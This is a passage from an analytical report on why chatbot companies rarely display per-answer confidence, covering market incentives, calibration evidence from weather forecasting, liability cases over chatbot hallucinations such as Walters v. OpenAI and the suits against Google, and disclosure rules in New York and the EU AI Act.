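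The analogy with chatbots is imperfect, because Hilton earns money from its extras while OpenAI doesn't earn more when ChatGPT gets a date wrong. But a warning could fail to win customers for the same reason. Suppose a new company advertises that other chatbots make confident mistakes and that its own chatbot marks doubtful claims. Someone persuaded by the advertisement can keep using ChatGPT and look up the facts that matter. If that is less trouble than switching, the advertisement makes ChatGPT's users more careful without winning them over.

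Hidden fees can become less profitable as buyers learn to avoid them. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay fewer avoidable fees the longer they have had an account. Chatbot users can't learn to avoid errors as easily, because errors could appear almost anywhere, while bank fees follow fixed rules.

### Looking worse by being first

The first company to show doubt may make its product look less reliable than its rivals'. Suppose two assistants each give 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. One marks 100 answers as doubtful, including 35 of the wrong ones, and the other marks none. A user who checks only the marked answers misses 15 errors with the first assistant and 50 with the second. But someone who tries both for an afternoon sees doubts only from the first, and may conclude that it is less reliable.

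Evidence about the assistants' real error rates might not correct this impression. The psychologist Christopher Chabris told Big Think that people prefer a more decisive forecaster even when they can see that the forecaster has been less accurate.

In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) studied what happens when advisers compete for buyers. Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weight from photographs, and before each guess they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely explains that the advisers spread percentages over weight ranges, so one might give a 70% chance to 170–179 pounds and smaller chances to other ranges. Before choosing, buyers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weights the adviser favoured.

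More confident advisers found more buyers, and the advisers' answers became more precise over eight rounds. According to a New Scientist report quoted in *Convince with Confidence*, this increase in precision disappeared when buyers were only deciding whether to buy from a single adviser. Buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Radzevick and Moore found that competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

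In *Leadership & overconfidence*, Moore and Bazerman (2023) describe a similar "arms race" among politicians. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) note research suggesting that advisers sometimes exaggerate their confidence on purpose because they expect to be penalized for expressing doubt, though advisers are often sincerely overconfident.

All the advisers in the weight-guessing experiment had to state their confidence, and competition led them to inflate it. If every chatbot had a confidence display, companies could be tempted to inflate theirs too. A company could mark fewer answers as uncertain or choose a generous threshold for "high confidence". But buyers in the experiment had to choose an adviser before seeing the advice. Chatbot users can read the answers and stay with one product for years, so accuracy has more chance to affect which product they choose.

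### When overconfidence backfires

Buyers sometimes punish overconfidence, but mainly when it is stated in words. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose a partner for a task in which a better joint score improved their chance of winning $50. Some read statements from two candidates, one who claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round and one who expected to have scored below average. The others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. One spoke confidently with his arms stretched over the neighbouring chairs, while the other hunched forward and spoke softly.

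At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one. Two further experiments, one with women as the candidates, had similar results.

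Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. The candidate in the video had never claimed to be good at the task, so the score didn't prove him wrong. In a later experiment, confident body language also backfired when it was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out to be false.

A chatbot's plain, fluent sentences may work like the confident posture, making readers trust the answer without stating how sure the model is. When an answer is wrong, the company can cite the disclaimer under the chat window. Printing "95%" beside the answer would take away that excuse. This comparison extends a finding about people to software, but it fits Warren and colleagues' result that trust fell most when a confident display accompanied a wrong answer.

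### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Weather forecasting shows that a company can display uncertainty and still be popular, though the probabilities may not be accurate. The Weather Channel reached more than 87 million American households on television when Bickel and Kim (2008) tested its forecasts in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. They collected 169,163 forecasts from its website over 14 months and compared them with rainfall records at 42 locations.

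The Weather Channel's forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated when they gave a 40% to 90% chance of rain. The low probabilities it gave were much too high. It forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, but it rained only about 270 times (5.5%) instead of nearly 1,000.

The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain, especially further ahead. Among its forecasts for eight days ahead, 1,255 gave 40% and 4,082 gave 60%, but only 95 gave 50%. The weather can't explain that gap. The company may have thought that 50% would look like a refusal to forecast, though Bickel and Kim don't establish its reasons.

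Bickel and Kim suggest that the bias toward overstating small chances of rain could be a by-product of the forecasters' software. Forecasters didn't set the probability directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software adjusted the probability to match. So the bias may not have a commercial motive, although one is easy to imagine, since people probably resent getting wet more than carrying an umbrella they don't need.

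Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, confirmed the earlier results with almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. In most cases, The Weather Channel's forecasts were no more skilful than those of the National Weather Service, a government agency. The agency also simplified its display by not showing a 0% chance of rain and usually leaving out 10%, so even a noncommercial forecaster doesn't always show every probability.

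The Weather Channel didn't have the first mover's problem, because the National Weather Service also published rain probabilities. Anyone could check The Weather Channel's forecasts by recording them and comparing them with rain gauges. Researchers could test a chatbot's confidence labels in a similar way, using questions with known answers. But The Weather Channel still published skewed probabilities, so competition and public testing might not stop chatbot companies from publishing skewed confidence labels either.

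### When showing confidence would pay

AI companies are most likely to profit from showing a model's confidence when their customers bear the cost of errors and can test the product before buying it. Many business customers meet both conditions, including those that already buy invoice-reading software with confidence scores. An insurer could run two assistants on 1,000 old claims, count the errors each leaves unmarked and choose the better one. It wouldn't have to rely on either vendor's reputation or work out what their confidence labels mean.

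The two assistants in the earlier example show how much the marks could be worth. Suppose checking an answer costs $5 and always reveals any error it contains.

| Cost of each missed error | Check nothing | Check the 100 marked answers | Check all 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $500 | $650 | $5,000 |
| $200 | $10,000 | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| $1,000 | $50,000 | $15,500 | $5,000 |

Checking only the marked answers is cheapest for the insurer when a missed error costs between about $14 and $300. Below that range, it is cheaper to check nothing, and above it, to check everything. A company selling a recipe assistant would therefore gain little from the marks. In the most dangerous medical uses, customers would need a better detector before they could safely leave unmarked answers unchecked.

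Some consumers might also choose a chatbot because it shows uncertainty. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. A company could make the display optional, or use it only for subjects such as health and law, where Warren and colleagues found the most demand. Customers who want to see uncertainty could then do so without the chatbot changing much for everyone else.

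The company whose model makes the fewest errors would risk the least by being the first to mark uncertain answers, since a good detector would mark few of its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon made far fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis test, which suggests that Google could have an advantage. But users couldn't judge accuracy from the number of marks alone, because a rival could mark nothing. Independent testers could show the difference by publishing how many errors remain in each chatbot's unmarked answers.

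## Does showing confidence raise or lower legal risk?

Marking doubtful answers warns users, but people who sue the company can quote those warnings against it. The law doesn't yet clearly favour either showing or hiding a model's confidence. General disclaimers helped OpenAI win one of the first American defamation cases over a statement a chatbot made up, but in two later cases against Google, judges let claims proceed despite its disclaimers. None of these rulings depended on a confidence score.

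No AI company appears to have said publicly that fear of lawsuits shaped a confidence display or kept one out of a product. The legal motive is therefore an inference from which choices seem to lower legal risk.

### What a stored score could prove

Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose, and the company's records show that its software had estimated a 40% chance that the dose was right. A lawyer for the injured user would argue that the company knew the answer was probably wrong and showed it anyway.

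How damaging a low confidence score is depends on what the person suing has to prove. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, so a low score that nobody acted on would help the user a lot. Public figures who sue for defamation in the United States must meet a higher standard, called actual malice, by proving that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, describes reckless disregard as a high degree of awareness that the statement was probably false.

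In the Delaware case *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explains that when the defendant is an organization, the people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. A confidence score in a log that no employee has read probably doesn't meet that test. But it could supply the kind of evidence whose absence helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. The judge in that case found no evidence that anyone at the company had "any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false.

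The legal risk also depends on what the score measures. If the 40% were a token probability, the company could reply that it only reflected uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "500 mg" or "0.5 g". A tested score for the whole claim would be much harder to explain away, so a company that worries about lawsuits has a reason not to build a good detector.

A company has much less reason to hide confidence scores it already keeps, because a court can order it to hand them over. If the scores are likely to come out anyway, the company is better off having shown them to users as a warning.

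Deleting confidence scores is risky because courts can penalize a party for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit. They can also assume that evidence a party fails to produce would have hurt its case. Rivers (2024) did this on a small scale in the Canadian tribunal decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Air Canada disputed a customer's claim about a reduced fare but gave no figure of its own, so Rivers accepted the customer's figure.

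There seems to be little legal scholarship on confidence scores as evidence of what an AI company knew. *Machine Testimony* (2017), a Yale Law Journal article, covers machine output as courtroom evidence in general, from early blood tests and the "Drunk-O-Meter" to Google Earth.

*The wrong kind of information* (Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider, 2023), an economics paper, models a related problem. People choose between a risky project and a safe one, and if the project causes harm, a court judges them on the part of their information that it can verify. This deters bad projects, but it can also discourage people from using good information that the court can't verify. A court can verify a logged score of 40% more easily than an engineer's unrecorded judgment that the detector is unreliable on drug names. A company could respond by blocking every answer with a low score, including many that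 were right and useful.

### A wrong dose under three kinds of claim

A hypothetical case illustrates the arguments for showing confidence. A parent asks a chatbot how much of a liquid medicine to give a child. The chatbot recommends twice the correct dose, and the child becomes ill. The company's software had given the answer a confidence score of 40%, and in tests about 40% of answers with that score were right. The parent saw only the usual notice that the chatbot can make mistakes.

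The parent could first argue that the company failed in its *duty to warn*. A maker has to warn users about dangers that it knows or should know about and they may not recognize. The company would reply that the notice under every answer was a warning. The parent would say that this notice was inadequate because it also appeared under thousands of correct answers, and the company could have warned about this dose in particular.

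The parent would also have to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury, which is difficult. In the hedging experiment by Kim and colleagues, only about a third of people said they had searched the internet after seeing "I'm not sure". The company could cite this result to argue that the parent would have given the dose anyway.

A *design defect* claim challenges how the company designed the product. In many American states, the injured person must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Here, that could be a mark beside doubtful doses, an automatic search, or a rule against giving doses with low confidence scores.

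Courts then weigh the cost of the alternative against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula in 1947, in a negligence case about a barge. A precaution is worth taking if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. To compare a partial remedy, P should be the reduction in probability that the precaution achieves.

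Suppose the chatbot answers a million questions about doses each year and gets 10,000 wrong. If one wrong answer in 1,000 causes an injury, and each injury costs $200,000 on average, the errors cause ten injuries a year, costing $2 million. A detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, which is roughly how well the best probe for invented details performs. If half of users check flagged doses, and those who check always find the error, the flags prevent 3.5 injuries a year and avoid $700,000 in injury costs.

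The detector costs $300,000 a year to run. It flags 106,000 answers, and users check 53,000 of them. If each check takes $2 worth of their time, the total burden is $406,000. Leaving out the flags would look unreasonable, since that burden is less than the $700,000 of harm they would prevent. But if only one wrong answer in 2,000 caused an injury, the flags would prevent $350,000 of harm, and leaving them out would be defensible.

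These figures are invented, but they show why an existing score matters. If the company already runs the detector for its own purposes, it is already paying most of the $300,000 that showing flags would otherwise cost. The parent could then argue that the company rejected a safer design that it had mostly paid for.

However, American courts have often refused to treat information as a product. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people became seriously ill after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which mushrooms to eat, and a federal appeals court held that the publisher wasn't liable. Courts may treat software differently. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the companion chatbot Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed, though the companies later agreed to settle. The parent would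 therefore do better to argue that the product should have flagged the answer as uncertain than to sue over the wrong answer itself.

The third claim, *negligent misrepresentation*, is about careless false statements. According to Rivers, a claimant under Canadian law must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, they reasonably relied on it, and they suffered a loss as a result. The dose was wrong and the child was ill. The score of 40% would help the parent prove negligence, but the disclaimer would help the company argue that relying on the answer was unreasonable. The duty of care might be easier to establish for a pharmacy's own chatbot than for a free general-purpose one.

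What the company displays changes its position under all three claims.

| Claim | 40% score hidden | "Low confidence, check this dose" | "High confidence" on the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn | The general notice may be inadequate | The company gave a specific warning at the right moment | The label may undercut the general notice |
| Design defect | The unused score suggests a safer design | The parent must propose something safer still, such as withholding the dose | The parent can attack the detector as well as the answer |
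| Negligent misrepresentation | The score suggests carelessness, but the notice weakens reliance | Reliance is hard to justify | Reliance is easy to justify, and the label may itself be misleading |

A cautious lawyer might therefore accept low-confidence warnings but resist high-confidence labels. The warnings still carry some risk, because the detector in this example misses 30% of wrong doses. A parent harmed by an unmarked dose could argue that the missing mark was reassuring, and some readers do seem to treat unmarked text as approved.

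### How disclaimers helped OpenAI

Walters v. OpenAI is the main American decision on a chatbot's disclaimers. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT instead described a nonexistent case in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

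Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, on three separate grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover. OpenAI's warnings helped it on the first two grounds because they made it less reasonable for Riehl to believe the output and were part of the evidence that OpenAI had taken care. OpenAI's law firm in the case, Gibson Dunn, also cites the company's efforts to warn users as a reason it won.

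This is a weaker argument for relying on a general disclaimer alone than it first appears, because Riehl had also received warnings about his particular request. According to AEI, the judge noted that ChatGPT had told Riehl it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. Those messages were closer to a low-confidence warning than to the general disclaimer under the chat window, and the judge counted them in OpenAI's favour.

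The facts were also unusually good for OpenAI. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and within 90 minutes he knew it had done so here. Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, draws only limited lessons from such a weak case. It says there is little point in bringing more defamation claims if disclaimers are enough to defeat them.

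Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes make things up. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. A claimant who found an unused confidence score could argue more narrowly that the company ignored a warning sign about one particular answer.

The judge also relied on unchallenged expert testimony that OpenAI's efforts to prevent errors were "industry-leading". Goldman's blog points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI largely sets the industry's standard. It adds that courts may have to ask whether a defendant should have adopted newer methods that work better than the usual ones. Because no big chatbot normally shows confidence, each company can say its product meets the prevailing standard. If one company introduced a display that clearly reduced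 harm, its rivals would find it harder to make that claim.

Disclaimers may also protect companies less as models improve. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, argues that as people come to trust AI more, they will be more likely to take its output as fact despite any disclaimer. Companies would then find it harder to claim that nobody would believe their chatbots.

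### The cases against Google

Google has relied on the same defence for AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, sued in Illinois after Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. Google replied in January 2026 that ordinary users wouldn't believe the Overviews conveyed facts because of its disclaimers, according to the legal news report Mealey's *Google* (2026).

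This defence works best if the warning applies equally to everything. If Google marked some statements in an Overview as doubtful but not the one about Keene, it would be harder for Google to argue that users should treat every statement as a possible mistake, because it would have shown them where to be careful. This may be the best legal argument for a uniform disclaimer, though Google hasn't given it as a reason for using one.

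So far the defence hasn't ended Keene's case. In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of it proceed and found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). In an amended complaint filed on 14 October, Keene alleges that he first complained to Google in May 2025, that the company apologized privately, and that Overviews still contained false statements about him in late September 2026. He has to prove actual malice and is relying mainly on his complaints to Google to do so.

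The activist Robby Starbuck makes a similar argument in his Delaware case against Google. He says his letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department before its AI produced the 22 statements he is suing over, which included false accusations of rape and a fictitious criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had cited its disclaimers, but the judge wanted evidence of what they said, how prominent they were and whether the people who saw the false statements had also seen the disclaimers.

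That ruling decides very little about who is right, because at this stage a Delaware court assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Adams even provisionally accepted that Google's AI might have been correct when it "admitted" to giving false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and to having a deliberate bias against people like him. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, since it may have invented that too. A court willing to consider such an account, even provisionally, would surely consider a score that the company's own software had recorded.

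Both cases also suggest that a company can't avoid evidence that it knew about a false statement by not keeping confidence scores. A person who finds the statement can write to the company, and that letter is clearer evidence of what the company knew than a probability would be. Confidence scores matter most for the first error, before anyone has complained.

A lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, could test a lower standard of fault. The company says AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that none of the cited pages supported this. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. In a letter sent with the complaint, the company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million, and it later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

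The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes this as a considerably stronger case than earlier ones, because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. A private claimant can usually win by proving negligence, so evidence that Google had a cheap way to spot unsupported statements would help Wolf River much more than it would help Starbuck. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. No court seems to have ruled on the disclaimers since then.

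### Must users check for themselves?

AI companies often give users links and advise them to verify what they read. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot said he could apply for one within 90 days of the date on his ticket. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip.

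Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's answers and that Moffatt could have found the correct information on its website. Rivers rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to know that one part was less accurate than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

A link to the right answer didn't protect Air Canada. A confidence warning might have, because it would have shown Moffatt which part of the website to doubt. But the case is only a small-claims decision about an airline that got its own policy wrong. A company running a general chatbot has a much weaker duty to someone who asks it about the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The decision also doesn't mention any disclaimer on Air Canada's chatbot.

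A regional court in Munich took a similar view of AI Overviews on 28 May 2026, when it granted an interim injunction to a publisher that an Overview had wrongly linked to subscription scams. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law protects ordinary search engines from liability until someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court held that Google was directly liable for the Overview's statements because an Overview composes new statements instead of listing other people's. It also rejected the argument that users had a duty to check.

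Accounts of the ruling differ on the disclaimer. Vetrugno writes that the Overview carried no visible warning that it might be unreliable, while ASIS International (2026), an association of security professionals, reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient. If the first account is right, the decision does not rule out that a company could avoid liability by putting a clear warning next to a doubtful statement.

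Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Foo, *Google to challenge German ruling*, 2026). Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that companies can be liable for what their AI generates, and the Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Google responded to the Munich ruling by saying that the "overwhelming majority" of Overviews provide accurate information (quoted in The Decoder, *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with its argument in Illinois that ordinary users wouldn't take Overviews as fact.

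### An accuracy claim in Texas

Numbers create a different legal risk because someone can test them. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and may have misled hospitals.

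The two sides settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but for five years it must explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about.

A rate that low is very hard to prove. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

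A confidence percentage is much easier to disprove than a general warning. If a chatbot shows "95%" beside 200 answers and only 150 are right, the display is misleading, and any journalist or regulator could count the errors. "ChatGPT can make mistakes" can't be disproved this way. The Pieces settlement was about advertising for a whole product, not a score on one answer, but it suggests why a company's lawyers would prefer the general warning. They would have less reason to object to "please check this date" than to a percentage, because it doesn't promise any particular accuracy.

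### Europe's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces rules from 1985 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the company was careless. What the company knew therefore matters less than in an American negligence case.

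Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider how the company presented the product, including its labels and instructions, so they would consider both a static disclaimer and a confidence warning. But according to the directive's introductory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also can't use contract terms to exclude their liability to an injured person.

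The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some property damage and data loss. Property damage counts unless the owner uses the property only for work, while data loss counts only if the owner doesn't use the data for work at all. The directive wouldn't cover Moffatt's extra airfare or Wolf River's lost contracts, but it would cover harm to the child given the wrong dose of medicine if a court accepted that the chatbot itself was defective.

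That is uncertain because the directive's introductory text also excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is bad advice of the same kind. The parent would reply that the defect lies in software that computed a low confidence score and didn't act on it.

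The directive's rules on evidence could force companies to disclose such scores. Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Courts can also presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

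A company that stores confidence scores may therefore have to hand them over in Europe even if it never showed them to anyone. A company that never computed any has none to disclose, but it would still have to defend a product that gave no specific warning. Companies can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but a chatbot company would struggle to do so because there is so much published research on detecting a model's errors.

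### Do companies stay silent for legal reasons?

OpenAI and Google have both used general disclaimers as a defence in court, so these warnings have legal value. Microsoft's description of the consumer Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" also seems to have been written by a lawyer. But a company that values its disclaimer hasn't necessarily rejected a confidence display for legal reasons. It could show both, and in Walters general and specific warnings both supported the defence.

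Some of the companies' behaviour doesn't fit the legal explanation. Microsoft told administrators in 2025 that its workplace Copilot Chat would show no AI disclaimer by default. A company driven mainly by fear of lawsuits would probably have kept the disclaimer, since it is the easiest protection to provide. For years, Google let Gemini's users highlight doubtful statements, and it apparently never decided that this was too risky.

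Amazon and Microsoft also sell invoice readers with confidence scores, but this is weaker evidence because their business customers can agree in a contract on who pays for errors, and usually have staff to check the doubtful fields. A company can't make the same arrangement with a parent looking up a dose of medicine.

Lawyers may still have advised against confidence displays, but such advice is normally confidential. The lawsuits could reveal some engineering details. If Starbuck's case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange evidence, his lawyers can ask whether Google's systems scored the statements about him, who could see the scores, and why users saw only a disclaimer.

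## What do laws and proposals require companies to disclose?

None of the main American or European rules appears to require a chatbot company to tell users how confident its model is in a particular answer. A few require companies to disclose accuracy figures, but to the businesses and public bodies that use an AI system, not to the people affected by it. In 2026 officials vetoed, postponed or withdrew several of the rules that came closest to requiring this.

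Disclosure rules can require a general warning, an average accuracy figure, or information about the reliability of a particular answer. If a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a general warning would say that the answer may be wrong. An average might tell a business customer that the assistant gets 92% of history questions right. Only a disclosure about this particular answer would alert the user to check the year.

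| Rule or bill | What the company must disclose | Who gets it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's notice bill | That AI output may be inaccurate | Every user | Vetoed in November |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the user is dealing with an AI | Every user | Applies since August |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy figures for high-risk systems | The organization using the system | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
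| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Help in interpreting a high-risk system's output | The people overseeing it | Postponed to the same dates |
| US health-software rule (HTI-1) | How a predictive tool was built and how well it performs | Clinicians and hospitals | Requirement ends on 28 December |
| RISE Act, a US Senate bill | Performance, limitations and the model's instructions, in return for immunity | The public and professional users | Not passed |

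### New York's vetoed notice

New York nearly required the kind of warning that most chatbots already show. On 9 March 2026, its legislature passed a bill that would have required anyone who owned, licensed or operated a generative AI system to display a clear notice that its output "may be inaccurate". Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* describes the bill as 30 lines long. A lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* thought it would probably be the first such law in the country.

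The sponsors, Clyde Vanel and Kristen Gonzalez, introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual-harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. Their original text, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025), required a "warning" that output might be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". The version that passed required only a notice that output might be inaccurate.

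Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). She objected that it covered every generative AI system regardless of context, including artistic content not meant as fact, and so might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, and Netflix had lobbied her about it. The law would have changed little for ChatGPT's users, who already see a notice, but more for Grok's, because Grok's warning is in the terms of service and not on the screen where people type.

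The industry's objections are also relevant to any future rule about confidence. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wrote to Hochul that the bill set penalties of up to $1,000 per violation without explaining what counted as a violation. Suppose a chatbot without the notice answered a million prompts a day in New York, across 200,000 sessions. The maximum penalty would be $200 million a day if each session counted as a violation, and $1 billion a day if each prompt did.

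The letter also warned of "alert fatigue", in which people learn to ignore a message they see constantly. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the disclaimers companies display voluntarily. A mark that appeared only beside doubtful claims would interrupt people less often. Companies could also omit it from poems and stories, which would meet part of Hochul's objection.

The free-speech argument is harder to answer. CCIA told Hochul that courts have allowed mandatory warnings only where the science is beyond dispute, as with cigarettes. That standard is stricter than the test the Supreme Court set in *Zauderer* (1985), which lets governments require purely factual and uncontroversial information in advertising if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Hardly anyone disputes that a chatbot may be wrong, but a statement such as "This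 answer has a 60% chance of being right" is more open to dispute because experts could measure that chance in different ways. A law requiring confidence figures could therefore be easier to challenge in court than one requiring a general warning, even though the figures would be more useful.

Vanel hopes to negotiate a compromise with the governor in 2027.

### What the EU requires, and for whom

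The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The company that provides such a system must give instructions to the deployer, the organization that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires these instructions to state how accurate the system is expected to be, how the provider measured this and what could change it. Where appropriate, they must also cover the system's performance for specific groups of people. The European Commission's *Article 15* repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels. Neither article mentions the reliability of an individual output.

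A system's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on borderline cases. Suppose a bank uses a system to assess 1,000 loan applications. It is right about 98% of the 800 clear cases (784) and 58% of the 200 borderline ones (116), or 900 in total. The instructions could truthfully state an accuracy of 90%, but a loan officer assessing a borderline application would need to know that the figure for such cases is 58%.

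Article 13 gives neither applicants nor most chatbot users a right to these instructions. Someone who uses an AI system for personal purposes isn't a deployer. Whether a system is high-risk also depends on its intended purpose, so a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk when somebody asks it about a drug dose.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closest to requiring a confidence display. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically. A good confidence display could help with all of this, but the Act lets providers choose other measures, including ones that the deployer carries out, such as a bank training its loan officers.

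It is also unclear how much it helps to remind people about automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act. They conclude that effective safeguards will need more research on how people work with AI, and note that the Act leaves important value judgments to developers and users.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the digital omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery.

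Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The EU did not postpone this duty. Article 50 also covers machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, labels on deepfakes, and notices about systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric data. It does not require companies to disclose how likely an answer is to be right.

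The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that a notice telling people AI is involved will let them "calibrate their trust in the content accordingly". But the notice is the same for every answer, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking Article 50, which doesn't prohibit presenting a guess as a fact.

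### Accuracy about people

European data protection law applies to individual statements about identifiable people. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error. In March 2025 it filed another complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who ChatGPT had said was convicted of murdering two of his sons. ChatGPT had mixed the invented crime with true details about his family and home town. It is unclear whether either complaint has led to a decision.

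In noyb's view, a disclaimer doesn't excuse false statements about people. Europe's data protection authorities took a similar position in a May 2024 joint report on ChatGPT. They wanted OpenAI to tell users that ChatGPT's output could be biased or made up, but did not think this warning was enough to satisfy the accuracy principle.

By the same reasoning, a confidence label might not be enough. "Low confidence" beside a wrong date of birth would mislead fewer people, but the date would still be wrong. The principle therefore gives companies more reason to have a chatbot decline to answer than to have it show doubt. It also doesn't cover bridges or most other subjects people ask about.

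### Health software loses its label

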